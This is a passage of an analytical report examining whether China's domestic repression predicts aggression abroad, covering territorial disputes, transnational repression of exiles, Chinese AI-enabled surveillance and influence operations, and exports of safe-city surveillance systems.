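| Burma under Ne Win, 1962–88 | Military rule, no free press, campaigns against ethnic minorities | Stayed neutral and invaded nobody |
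| Albania under Enver Hoxha, 1944–85 | Secret police, prison camps and a ban on religion | Fell out with its allies and invaded nobody |

The table shows that expansion does not require repression at home, and that repression does not always lead to expansion. Britain built the largest empire in history while its own citizens were among the freest in the world, whereas Burma and Albania were repressive but did not expand. But the table cannot show how often repressive states expand, because its examples are famous or convenient ones. Adding imperial Japan would make the link look stronger, and adding a dozen small dictatorships would make it look weaker.

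Ne Win's government in Burma treated minorities brutally. In 1978 a military operation drove some 200,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Yet his foreign policy was so cautious that in 1979 Burma left even the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that avoided both Cold War blocs. But Burma was poor, fought rebels throughout his rule and bordered China and India, so its restraint is weak evidence of what Ne Win would have done with a powerful army. The same is true of Hoxha.

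Nazi Germany is the strongest case for those who link repression at home to aggression abroad. Its persecution of Jews was well under way years before its first conquests, and the same racial ideology drove both. But Hitler had written in the 1920s that Germany should take land in the east, so observers did not have to infer his foreign aims from the camps. His example is a reason to ask whether a repressive government believes it should take other people's territory. It is less useful for judging governments that repress because they fear losing power.

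Soviet repression and expansion did not rise and fall together, so a forecast based only on the number of Soviet prisoners would have missed much of the country's aggression abroad. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the prisoners in the labour camps and ended mass executions. They then sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep each country under Moscow's control after its communist leaders had embraced reform. Stalin's earlier annexations, in 1939 and 1940, owed a good deal to the opportunity his pact with Hitler gave him.

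Britain and the United States show that a free society may protect only the people who can vote. During the revolt in Kenya in the 1950s, British colonial authorities held tens of thousands of people in camps without trial, while Britons at home kept their courts and newspapers. Whether this counts as repression at home or coercion abroad depends on whether one treats Kenya as part of the British state. Critics of China who call Xinjiang a colony face a similar question, because how a government treats a colony may reveal little about how it treats independent countries.

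Democracies rarely fight each other but fight non-democracies at normal rates, according to *The Democratic Peace*, a chapter in an online guide to research on war. World Politics Review (2022) goes further, saying that stable democracies are more likely to go to war against non-democracies. On either account, China can take little reassurance from the United States being a democracy, and Americans have one less reason to expect peace with China because it is not one.

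For the argument about AI, the most important comparison is between repressive great powers and freer ones. Nearly all the great powers since 1815 have at some point taken territory or controlled weaker states by force. This suggests that power predicts coercion better than repression does, and that a China with a large lead in AI would be worth worrying about even if it had no detention camps. Repression may matter more for the most extreme ambitions, since Nazi Germany and imperial Japan made the most violent bids for regional empires in the twentieth century. But two or three cases cannot establish that, and the Soviet Union after 1945 was severely repressive yet cautious enough to avoid a direct war with the United States.

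## How has China treated other states while repressing unrest at home?

China has land borders with 14 countries, and the Communist Party inherited disputes along most of them when it took power in 1949. If harshness at home carried over into foreign policy, China should have handled these disputes harshly, especially while the Party was crushing unrest nearby.

China made most of its offers to compromise in territorial disputes when the Communist Party faced a revolt or a political crisis at home, according to *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, a 2005 article in *International Security* by the MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel. He counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China had settled 17 of them, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. It had also offered substantial compromises in 17, including the unsettled disputes with India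 and Bhutan but not those over Hong Kong and Macao, which Britain and Portugal agreed to return without any real concession from China.

### Land in return for help against rebels

Fravel argues that governments usually prefer to leave a territorial dispute alone, because fighting is risky and giving up land is unpopular. But an open dispute also harms relations with the neighbour. That matters little in quiet times but a great deal during a rebellion near the border, when the neighbour could shelter or arm the rebels. A threatened government may then give up land in return for help, such as closing the border, handing over rebel leaders or recognising its rule over the rebellious region. A crisis far from any border can have a similar effect, since leaders want trade and peaceful borders while they deal with it.

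China was especially exposed to this problem. Ethnic minorities dominate the borderlands, which make up more than half of the country, and no government in Beijing had ruled these areas directly before 1949.

| Trouble at home | Main compromises | China's share of the disputed land |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma and Nepal, and a failed offer to India | 18% with Burma, 6% with Nepal |
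| Famine after the Great Leap Forward, and unrest in Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, and a draft understanding with the Soviet Union | 29% with Mongolia, 60% with Pakistan, none with Afghanistan |
| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam | About half with each |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | About 22%, 32% and, in the Pamir mountains of Tajikistan, 4% |

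Tibet is the clearest case. At the height of the revolt, perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of the region outside a few towns and the main roads. China had earlier declined to open border talks with Nepal and had let talks with Burma stall, but in early 1960 it reached preliminary agreements with both. Nepal let Chinese troops carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its soil. In April 1960 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, offered to recognise India's position in the eastern Himalayas if India accepted Chinese control of Aksai Chin, a high plateau in the west, but the talks failed.

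By 1962 the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise rapidly, had starved between 20 and 30 million people. More than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union across a border guarded by 110 Chinese soldiers. That January, three foreign policy advisers had written to Zhou and other leaders linking economic recovery to calmer relations abroad. China then opened talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan that it had previously refused, and conceded roughly 12,000 square kilometres to Mongolia.

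The Tiananmen episode fits this pattern less well, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made the opening concession in 1986, three years before the protests. The crisis seems to have made China more eager to finish a deal already under way.

In the 1990s, China gave up most of its territorial claim against Kazakhstan and wanted help against separatists in return. The Soviet Union's collapse had left Kazakhstan a weak new state with a long border on Xinjiang, where Uyghurs and others were staging demonstrations, bombings and attacks on the security forces. Though China could have pressed its full claim, it opened talks within a year and eventually settled for about 22% of the 2,420 square kilometres in dispute. In a leaked 1996 document, the Party told officials to use diplomacy to get neighbouring countries to "limit and weaken the activities of separatist forces" on their territory.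 Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, dissolved political parties, closed newspapers and arrested suspected militants.

The territorial settlement served Kazakhstan's territorial interests but was bad for the Uyghurs who lived there. Fravel notes that such behaviour is peaceful but that "its source is not necessarily benign". The settlement is evidence against the view that China generally wants more land, but also evidence that the Party will use its influence to get other governments to do some of its repression.

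### How reassuring are the settlements?

China's record on its land borders is fairly reassuring. Tajikistan was coming out of a civil war when China dropped nearly all of a 28,000-square-kilometre claim that Chinese governments had pressed since the nineteenth century. China also signed detailed treaties that make its old claims harder to revive. An expansionist state would be less likely to do that, even if it might give up land temporarily in exchange for quiet.

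The figure of 17 out of 23 still slightly overstates China's willingness to compromise. By Fravel's estimates, the settled disputes covered only about a third of the contested land, while the dispute with India alone covers more than half. Much of the land China gave up was mountain and desert. It never compromised over Taiwan, which has about 23 million people, or over Hong Kong or Macao, all of which its leaders see as parts of the Chinese homeland. It compromised over only one of four groups of offshore islands, giving a small island to communist North Vietnam.

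China's weakness matters too. It lacked a firm hold on its own frontiers, and after 1989 it also faced Western sanctions and had few friends. But it was always far stronger than Nepal or Kyrgyzstan and could have bargained harder with both.

Albert Wolf offered a different explanation in an exchange with Fravel, *Structural Sources of China's Territorial Compromise* (2006). A structural explanation attributes China's concessions to the balance of power between states, so China would have made them to win friends against stronger rivals, not to deal with rebels. In his original article, Fravel's main evidence against this kind of account is timing. China approached Burma, Nepal and India while its relations with the Soviet Union were still cordial. In the 1990s it signed most of its Central Asian agreements before the United States had much of a military presence in the region.

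The timing argument fits Tibet and Central Asia well. It is weaker for 1962, when China faced famine, unrest in Xinjiang and a worsening quarrel with Moscow at the same time. Fravel calls the rival explanation, that China compromised to build a coalition against the Soviet Union, "persuasive" for that year. But he points out that China was also negotiating with the Soviet Union, which would make little sense if that were its aim. His theory also does not explain three compromises, including a 2004 deal with Russia over two river islands that probably reflected a wish for closer ties.

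China's restraint depends on having rivals to worry about, if Wolf is right, or on the Party fearing revolt, if Fravel is right. A Party with firm control of its borderlands has less revolt to fear, and Fravel himself wrote in 2005 that the state's growing strength in the frontier regions made concessions to India and Bhutan less likely. On his theory, the police stations and checkpoints in Tibet and Xinjiang have removed one of China's reasons to compromise.

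In Fravel's cases, China made concessions when its leaders were afraid, and repression alone did not lead to concessions. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, was among the most violent periods of Party rule, yet it brought no new compromises. Fravel argues that the leaders had created that chaos deliberately, so at first it did not threaten them.

### When China has fought

In *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), Fravel found that China had used force 16 times, in six of its 23 territorial disputes. Five of these episodes concerned Taiwan and four the Indian border. On land, China fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbours strong enough to challenge its hold on disputed territory, and did not use force against weaker ones. It tended to use force when it thought its position in a dispute was getting worse. It gained less than 3% of the land it had contested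 by fighting.

Trouble at home made China more generous to neighbours who would settle, such as Mongolia, to which it gave land. It also helped push China into an offensive against India in 1962, when India seemed to be exploiting its weakness. India had set up dozens of posts in disputed areas that year, some of them behind Chinese positions, after China had spent several years extending its own control there. Chinese leaders were also dealing with the exodus from Xinjiang, and Taiwan was preparing to invade the mainland. Fravel argues that these other threats made India's advance look more dangerous.

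Fravel's count leaves out China's two largest wars because neither was mainly about disputed territory. In October 1950 China sent an army into North Korea as American-led forces approached the Chinese border. The army drove those forces far to the south and briefly held Seoul. In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam, which had just overthrown the Khmer Rouge, China's ally in Cambodia. Fravel says China's main purpose was to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in South-East Asia. Chinese troops withdrew after about a month. China annexed no country in either war, but the second is hard to call self-defence, because China invaded a smaller neighbour to punish its foreign policy.

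China also started the fighting with the Soviet Union in March 1969, when its troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. According to CNA, an American research organisation, the attack was meant to deter Moscow, which had massed troops on the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. China took a huge risk, because the Soviet Union was a much stronger nuclear power.

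These four conflicts did not consistently coincide with heavy repression at home. The Party was executing large numbers of supposed counter-revolutionaries as it entered the Korean War, and it attacked the Soviet patrol during the Cultural Revolution. But it invaded Vietnam while repression was easing, when Deng Xiaoping was starting economic reforms and the Party was clearing the names of many of Mao's victims. Four cases cannot rule out a connection, but in each one, events across the border explain the timing better than policing inside China does.

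### Is China unusually peaceful?

People who reject the argument from repression often say that China has never attacked a country it does not border, has only one military base abroad and spends little on its armed forces.

The first claim is false. In January 1974 China fought South Vietnam for part of the Paracel Islands, and South Vietnam had no border with China. Nor did South Korea, whose capital Chinese troops occupied in 1951. There are much older examples too. In the early fifteenth century the fleet of the Chinese admiral Zheng He fought a kingdom in Sri Lanka and carried off its ruler. A narrower claim holds up better. Since 1949 China has not fought a major war far from its own borders, and it has not annexed an internationally recognised state. (Tibet had governed itself for decades before Chinese troops took control in 1950–51, but few governments had recognised it.)

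Critics reply that a country can conquer a great deal of territory by attacking one neighbour after another. About two billion people live in the countries that border China by land, so many people would be at risk even if China attacked only its neighbours. Defenders of China answer that it regards Taiwan as unfinished business from a civil war, so Taiwan is a poor guide to its plans elsewhere. That is a reasonable point about motive, but the motive would make no difference to the Taiwanese if China attacked them.

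In the 1960s and 1970s Mao's government trained and armed communist insurgents in Burma, Thailand and Malaya, so some defenders are wrong to say that China has never secretly tried to overthrow a foreign government. Burma had settled its border with China in 1960, but from 1968 insurgents with Chinese weapons and advisers attacked it from Chinese territory. Support for these insurgencies is the best historical evidence that the Party has wanted to change how other countries are governed, and it coincided with extreme repression at home. Deng wound the policy down because he wanted trade and good relations with the region. The Party thus gave up this ambition while keeping its monopoly on power.

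The claim about bases is nearly right. China openly acknowledges only one overseas base, which opened in 2017 in Djibouti, in the Horn of Africa. Chinese forces also use a naval base in Cambodia, and China has built airstrips and harbours on artificial islands in the South China Sea that it considers its own territory. The United States has hundreds of military sites abroad. This difference shows that China cannot yet fight large wars in distant regions, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do if it could.

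China's military spending is low as a share of its economy but high in dollars. By common estimates, China spent about 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces in 2024, compared with 3.4% for the United States and 2.1% for France. In dollars it spent about $314 billion, second only to the United States and nearly five times as much as France. The low share is some evidence that China is not preparing to fight for world domination soon, because a government doing so would probably spend more, and China could afford to. But a rising state hiding its aims might also keep the share low.

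American history gives a reason to doubt that China's past conduct abroad shows what it would do with more power. In 1890 the United States had a small army and hardly any overseas territory, but ten years later it ruled the Philippines. A prediction based on its record up to 1890 would have missed this. This suggests that gaining power changes a state's aims as well as its abilities.

### What has changed since about 2010

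China's neighbours have had more reason to worry in recent years. In *Things Fall Apart* (2015), Fravel wrote that the good relations China had built since the Cold War were beginning to break down as it pressed its claims in the East and South China Seas. Between 2013 and 2015, China turned seven reefs in the Spratly Islands into artificial islands, several of which now have military runways. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected the legal basis for most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China ignored the ruling. It has also harassed Vietnamese and Malaysian vessels in waters where those countries have economic rights. Even Fravel, who documented China's compromises, concluded with Glaser in *How Much Risk Should the United States Run in the South China Sea?* (2022) that China seems intent on dominating that sea.

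Hand-to-hand fighting on the Indian border in June 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers, the first deaths there in decades. The two governments agreed on new patrol arrangements in October 2024. China has also built villages in areas claimed by Bhutan, and in 2020 it publicly disputed a part of eastern Bhutan that earlier border talks had not covered. The Bhutan case is small but troubling, because China used to leave weak neighbours like Bhutan alone.

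China's pressure on Taiwan has grown faster. Taiwan reported about 380 Chinese military flights in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024 into its air defence identification zone, a buffer that extends well beyond its territorial airspace. The Party has wanted Taiwan since 1949, but China can now use more force to pursue that aim.

Hong Kong is a different kind of evidence, because Britain handed it over in 1997 and no foreign state disputes that it belongs to China. But China had promised in a treaty with Britain to preserve the city's freedoms for 50 years. After huge protests in 2019, it imposed a national security law and the authorities jailed much of the opposition. This shows that the Party will break an international commitment when it thinks its control over Chinese territory is at stake. Breaking that commitment also weakens China's offer to Taiwan. The National Interest's *What Explains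 Chinese Aggression?* points out that Beijing still proposes "one country, two systems", the formula it promised Hong Kong.

China's foreign policy and domestic control both hardened under Xi Jinping, who took over in late 2012, but the timing gives only limited support to the idea that one caused the other. The National Interest dates the more assertive foreign policy to about 2010, before Xi and well before the mass detentions in Xinjiang. The places where China has been harshest at home and abroad do not match well either. Xinjiang has had the harshest repression, but its borders with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have stayed settled. China has put the most pressure on places it already claimed, such as Taiwan and the Spratlys.

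China's growing power is a simpler explanation for much of this. A richer China could afford more coastguard ships as well as more cameras, and other countries had less leverage over how it used either. Li, in *Applying offensive realism to the rise of China* (2015), argues that a rising power which cannot yet dominate its region will try above all to keep outside powers out, rewarding neighbours that accommodate its rise and punishing those that do not. This would explain, without reference to repression at home, why China can be generous in Central Asia and rough with the Philippines, an American ally. The theory also implies that China would go further once it could dominate the region.

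But power cannot be the whole explanation, because China's economy and army also grew quickly in the 1990s, when it compromised in eight disputes. It may have done so because it still lacked the navy to enforce its claims at sea, or because its leaders then shared power and had recently been badly frightened. The National Interest argues that China mostly behaves like any other great power, but also blames the concentration of power in Xi's hands and a diplomacy designed to impress nationalists at home. Both are effects of autocracy, but they work through bad judgement and domestic politics, and neither requires a wish to control foreigners.

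In *China: Balancing the US, Increasing Global Influence* (2025), Fravel describes the order China's leaders now want as one in which American power and liberal ideas have less influence, states do not interfere in each other's affairs, and the strongest states have special privileges. Non-interference protects the Party from foreign pressure over its conduct at home. China's neighbours have reason to fear the privileges, and its behaviour in the South China Sea gives them some idea of what these would involve.

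## Does China use the same tools against people in other countries?

China's police pursue people in other countries. This is called transnational repression when a state targets its own critics, exiles or minorities abroad. It is the most direct evidence that the Party's control crosses borders, because some of the same agencies do the work at home and overseas.

How much China's use of these tools abroad reveals about its wider ambitions depends on the target. A Chinese student in Paris is a citizen whom Beijing already claims the right to govern. A Uyghur with an American passport is not a Chinese citizen, though he may still have relatives in Xinjiang. If a Japanese politician has no connection to China, a wish to control the diaspora cannot explain a campaign against her.

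### Pressure on exiles and their families

*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports that Freedom House recorded 1,375 incidents of transnational repression between 2014 and 2025. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's, were responsible. China accounted for 319 incidents (23%), more than any other country, according to *Escalating efforts*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

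These figures cover only direct physical acts, such as detention, assault and deportation, so they leave out most threats and online harassment. A single event can also change them greatly. Freedom House had attributed 272 incidents to China by the end of 2024, and most of the rise since then is probably due to Thailand deporting 40 Uyghur men to China in a single day in February 2025.

China's share of these cases is less striking given that it has about a sixth of the world's people. Freedom House also lists Tajikistan and Cambodia among the major perpetrators, and neither is strong enough to dominate its own region. Repressive governments commonly hunt exiles, whatever their other aims abroad, so the practice is very weak evidence that China plans to dominate the world.

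The best account of how China targets people abroad is a 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Its reporters interviewed 105 people in 23 countries who said Chinese authorities had targeted them. Half said the authorities had also harassed their families in China. Sixty believed someone had followed or spied on them, and 22 reported threats or assaults by civilian supporters of the Chinese Communist Party. The reporters sought out people with such stories, so these figures don't measure how common the experience is among Chinese people abroad.

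The reporters also compared the interviews with a leaked 2013 police presentation from a county in Xinjiang. It listed 18 methods for controlling people the police considered a political threat. One, the "emotional influence of kinship", meant getting relatives to talk a person out of activism. Another, "cutting off oxygen", meant reducing the person's income and controlling their bank accounts. The exiles described much the same treatment, which is good evidence that the police used methods abroad that they had developed at home.

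Jiang Shengda, an artist from Beijing, was about to address a protest in Paris during Xi Jinping's visit in May 2024 when his mother telephoned from China. He guessed that the police had made her call, and he did not answer. Officers had been visiting his parents for months, and that night they demanded to meet his father. Jiang gave his speech anyway, but he said that other members of his group had given up activism after similar pressure on their families. Chinese police can apply this pressure to anyone with a relative within their reach, without agents in France or advanced technology.

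Messaging apps give the authorities another way to reach people abroad, because many emigrants depend on WeChat to talk to their families. In 2020 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat analysed files and images sent between accounts registered outside China and used the results to improve its censorship of accounts registered inside China. The findings do not show that the company passed these files and images to the police.

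China can also get other governments to act for it. Thailand held the 40 Uyghurs for more than a decade before sending them to China, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy foreign minister said that sending them helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China". Kazakhstan also returned suspected separatists to China in the 1990s. Both cases go beyond silencing critics, because China's power over a neighbour changed how that neighbour treated people on its own soil.

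### The police station in Manhattan

In 2022 Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Madrid, counted 102 overseas Chinese "police service stations" in 53 countries, mainly from Chinese official statements and media reports. The best documented was on East Broadway in New York's Chinatown. It opened in early 2022, and the FBI searched it that October and found a banner reading "Fuzhou Police Overseas Service Station, New York USA". (Fuzhou is a city in south-east China.)

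Of the two men charged, Chen Jinping pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiring to work as a Chinese agent. On 13 May 2026 a federal jury convicted the other, Lu Jianwang, a 64-year-old American citizen, of acting as an illegal agent and of obstructing justice by destroying evidence. The charges carry up to 30 years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bronx Man Convicted of Operating Police Station for the Chinese Government*, China's Ministry of Public Security controlled the station, and a ministry official asked Lu to locate a pro-democracy advocate who had fled to the United States.

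The jury acquitted Lu of conspiracy (Newsday, 2026), and his lawyers said prosecutors had turned a community leader's bureaucratic mistake into a crime. The office did help Chinese citizens renew their driving licences (Fortune, 2024). Supporters said pandemic travel restrictions had created the need for this service (Xu, 2026, *Community Leader Convicted in Case Tied to Alleged Chinese “Overseas Police Station”*).

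Beijing has given a similar account, saying that local volunteers at the stations helped Chinese citizens with paperwork during the pandemic and that no police officers worked there. It called the New York charges "fabricated", according to TVB News' *New York man convicted of operating Chinese spy outpost* (2026).

An office can renew driving licences and also help to find dissidents. But Lu's conviction proves less than the phrase "secret police station" suggests. It proves that he worked for the Chinese state without declaring it and destroyed evidence, but not that he threatened anyone or that the other stations on the list did the same work. American law requires people who act for a foreign government to notify the authorities, so even doing paperwork for the ministry without declaring it could be a crime.

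### Critics who are citizens of other countries

Some of China's targets are foreign citizens. In 2026 Malaysian officers detained Abdulhakim Idris, an American who runs a Uyghur research group in Washington, when he arrived to launch a book. They held him for more than 15 hours and deported him. Idris told ICIJ that Beijing was behind it, and that a contact in Malaysia had confirmed this. The Chinese embassy in Washington says allegations of transnational repression are fabricated. Chinese pressure is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from Idris and his supporters.

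Article 38 of the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 applies to offences committed outside Hong Kong by people who are not permanent residents. As written, it covers people of any nationality, anywhere in the world. The offences are secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and collusion includes asking a foreign government to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China. Hong Kong police could therefore arrest an American who had lobbied Congress for such sanctions and later changed planes in Hong Kong.

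Many countries prosecute foreigners for acts abroad that threaten their security, such as plotting an attack. Hong Kong's law is unusual because it treats so much ordinary politics as such a threat. In practice, the police have mostly used it against people from Hong Kong. They offered a reward of about $130,000 for Carmen Lau, a former district councillor living in Britain, and questioned two of her aunts and an uncle after she joined a protest in London. Five of her neighbours then received anonymous letters encouraging them to take her to the Chinese embassy and collect the reward. The Hong Kong government told ICIJ that it does not send anonymous letters.

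The Hong Kong police have sometimes targeted foreign citizens. In 2023 they offered a reward for Joey Siu, an American citizen who grew up in Hong Kong. In 2022 they told Hong Kong Watch, a British group that campaigns about Hong Kong, that its website endangered national security. They also threatened its chief executive, Benedict Rogers, who is British, with prison. Hong Kong claims jurisdiction over anyone in the world, but its police have used that claim against people who criticise how China governs its own territory.

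### Which of the AI tools exist?

It is easy to read too much into evidence about AI. Some of it describes working systems and some only proposals, and the people involved range from police to companies that may just hope to sell to them.

| Project | Who is behind it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of opinion in minority and foreign languages | State-funded university laboratories | Mostly research goals |
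| Social media "probe" | A user who claimed to have a government client | Project plans and promotional material |
| Warning system for Uyghur travellers | A user probably connected to a government body | A written proposal |
| "Cyber special operations" | A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | In use, on outside evidence that matches some of the user's claims |
| Posts about American data centres | Probably a private contractor for provincial governments | In use, with almost no audience |
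| GoLaxy's profiling and propaganda system | A company with ties to a state research institute | Databases, and apparent campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan |

Ryan and colleagues found that the Beijing laboratory building minority-language models plans to collect posts from Belt and Road countries and China's minority regions, and analyse them on the same monitoring platform. A computer scientist at another Beijing institute, who earlier developed opinion monitoring to support the crackdown in Xinjiang, has suggested similar uses for Hindi, Burmese and Indonesian, few of whose speakers are exiles from China.

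This is some evidence that Chinese researchers think tools for domestic control can be applied to foreign populations too. But a laboratory that depends on state funding has good reason to promise that its work will serve one of Xi's favourite programmes. Intelligence agencies in many countries also read foreign social media. A system that monitors opinion in Indonesia would be much more worrying if China could also punish Indonesians for what they wrote.

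The American company OpenAI has published several reports on accounts it banned from ChatGPT. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one user who asked for help planning a "probe" to scan Facebook, X, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either tool.

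OpenAI competes with Chinese companies and promotes its own products as "democratic AI", so it has an interest in publicising Chinese abuses. It also sees only people who choose ChatGPT over Chinese models. But its reports generally separate what it could confirm from what users claimed.

The strongest case appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. In one operation, people posing as American immigration officials warned a dissident that his public statements had broken the law. The user also said that teams ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek on their own computers, but OpenAI could not verify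 this.

Some of the user's claims matched outside evidence. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and false reports of his death had spread online in August 2023. The user also described a website that published dissidents' personal details, and the description matched a site that OpenAI had already linked to a Chinese campaign. The police therefore seem to run such operations, but they may have exaggerated their success in reports to their superiors.

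GoLaxy, a Chinese company, appears to use generative AI to mine social media profiles and write posts that seem authentic, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Its internal documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, though Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls it directly.

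Taiwan is the largest known target. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a contractor's database with about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island, and profiles of 75 political parties. The documents list a Chinese army psychological warfare unit and the government's Taiwan Affairs Office as clients. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the company also collected data on members of the US Congress. The contractor may have exaggerated its abilities and client list in its own documents, but it would be odd to build a database this large only for a sales pitch.

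Taiwan governs itself and holds free elections, so profiling its politicians and trying to influence its voters is interference in how another society is governed. The Party may still see GoLaxy's work there as an extension of domestic control, because it considers the Taiwanese to be Chinese.

### Campaigns against foreign publics

At least one campaign targeted a foreign politician rather than a Chinese exile or dissident. In October 2025, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement then asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her with negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents, and posts about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

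This campaign began as a response to criticism of the Party's rule at home, but it also tried to turn Japanese people against a Japanese politician over Japanese issues. Chinese police chose Takaichi to defend the regime. The same motive could extend to any foreign politician, because any of them may criticise China.

Other operations had little to do with dissent. In its 2025 report, OpenAI described accounts, probably in China, that produced posts attacking President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and accusing Vietnam of environmental damage in the South China Sea. Both countries have territorial disputes with China there. It is unclear whether the Chinese government was behind the posts, but they served its regional claims.

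OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes posts from accounts posing as Americans, which complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. It concludes that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an obvious interest in the subject. But if its account is right, the posts are hard to describe as defending the regime, because they didn't target the Party's critics and their likely purpose was to slow an economic and military rival.

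Some Chinese influence operations go beyond defending the regime. The posts about the Philippines and about data centres would make sense even if nobody in the target country had criticised or threatened the Party's rule, though the campaign against Takaichi probably would not. One could still call the posts defensive, since Chinese security doctrine treats technology and the economy as matters of national security, but a definition that includes American electricity prices is less useful because it would make almost any foreign operation defensive.

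China's covert propaganda campaigns abroad do not go very far beyond what other powerful states do. Russia runs similar campaigns, and in 2020 and 2021 the American military used fake accounts to disparage Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Powerful rival states commonly use covert propaganda, so China's use of it is only weak evidence of unusual ambition.

Most of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI found also reached almost nobody. The videos attacking Takaichi had at most four views each by late November 2025. The law enforcement user recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. One of the Vanderbilt researchers argued in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) that GoLaxy had removed the old limits of cost and labour. That may be true of producing propaganda, but OpenAI's evidence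 suggests that finding an audience is still difficult. However, poor results are only weak evidence about intentions, since a failed campaign can be as ambitious as a successful one.

### Which ambitions does this support?

There is very strong evidence that China wants to silence its critics abroad, including court cases, leaked police guidance, testimony from exiles in many countries, and the rewards that Hong Kong publicly offers for wanted activists. This conclusion does not depend on inferences from China's surveillance in Xinjiang.

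There is also good evidence that China uses these tools to get its way in its region. Thailand gave in to Chinese power when it deported the Uyghurs, and the documents on Taiwan suggest preparation for large-scale political interference. The evidence that China wants to shape how other states are governed is more mixed. It has tried to influence elections in Taiwan, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), but Taiwan is a special case because the Party claims it. Elsewhere, the known operations attack particular leaders and policies but do not try to replace elections with one-party rule.

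None of these cases shows an attempt to dominate the world. Proponents of the argument about AI could reply that China has been limited by its capabilities. Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat whom China detained from 2018 to 2021, told ICIJ that the Party's nature had not changed but its capabilities had: "They can do more, so they do more." That fits the growth of harassment abroad under Xi. But most of the known growth has been in pursuing people who challenge the Party's rule over China or Taiwan, and much less in trying to control foreigners who do not.

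The low risk of harassing people abroad further weakens the evidence. Yana Gorokhovskaia of Freedom House calls transnational repression "cheap and easy to do" and says it does little damage to governments' reputations. The Chinese state takes almost no risk when it telephones an exile's mother, and little more when it sets up a fake account. Trying to control a foreign country would carry enormous risks, and China's willingness to harass people abroad is very weak evidence about whether it would take those risks.

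## Who buys Chinese surveillance systems, and why are they sold?

Chinese companies sell foreign governments many of the tools that Chinese police use at home. Their best-known product is the safe city system, a package of cameras, networks, software and a command centre for a city or national police force. American politicians often call this trade the export of authoritarianism. If they are right, the Party wants to shape how other governments rule, a larger ambition than silencing exiles. But governments may buy these systems for their own reasons, and companies may sell them only for the money.

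### Counting the deals

The four economists who studied police purchases inside China have also made the most complete count of sales abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, starts from an index that Steven Feldstein compiled in 2019 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The index lists 1,300 sources on governments buying AI surveillance technology. The economists used software to extract the seller, buyer and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.

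They then searched the websites of every company in the index, and news about those companies, which raised the total to 1,377 deals. Feldstein's interest in surveillance states might have skewed his choice of companies, so they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. This brought the total to 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136. China was the seller in 250 deals (15%) and the United States in 215 (13%). Among the 100 largest economies, which the rest of the analysis covers, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

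The deals include a Huawei safe city system in Laos, security equipment from the German company Bosch for a bridge linking Hong Kong to the mainland, and Israeli software that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. The count includes sales to private companies, and a national camera network counts the same as a small contract. The economists know the price of only about 5% of the deals.

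They also cover only announced deals, so they miss secret sales, which may be most common when the buyer is a security service that doesn't have to answer to the press. American companies may keep quiet about selling to dictators, which would make China look more unusual than it is. The economists got similar results when they left the United States out of the comparison group, but that can't reveal hidden American sales. Announcements can also exaggerate, since a company may publicise a project that is never finished.

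### What is unusual about China's sales

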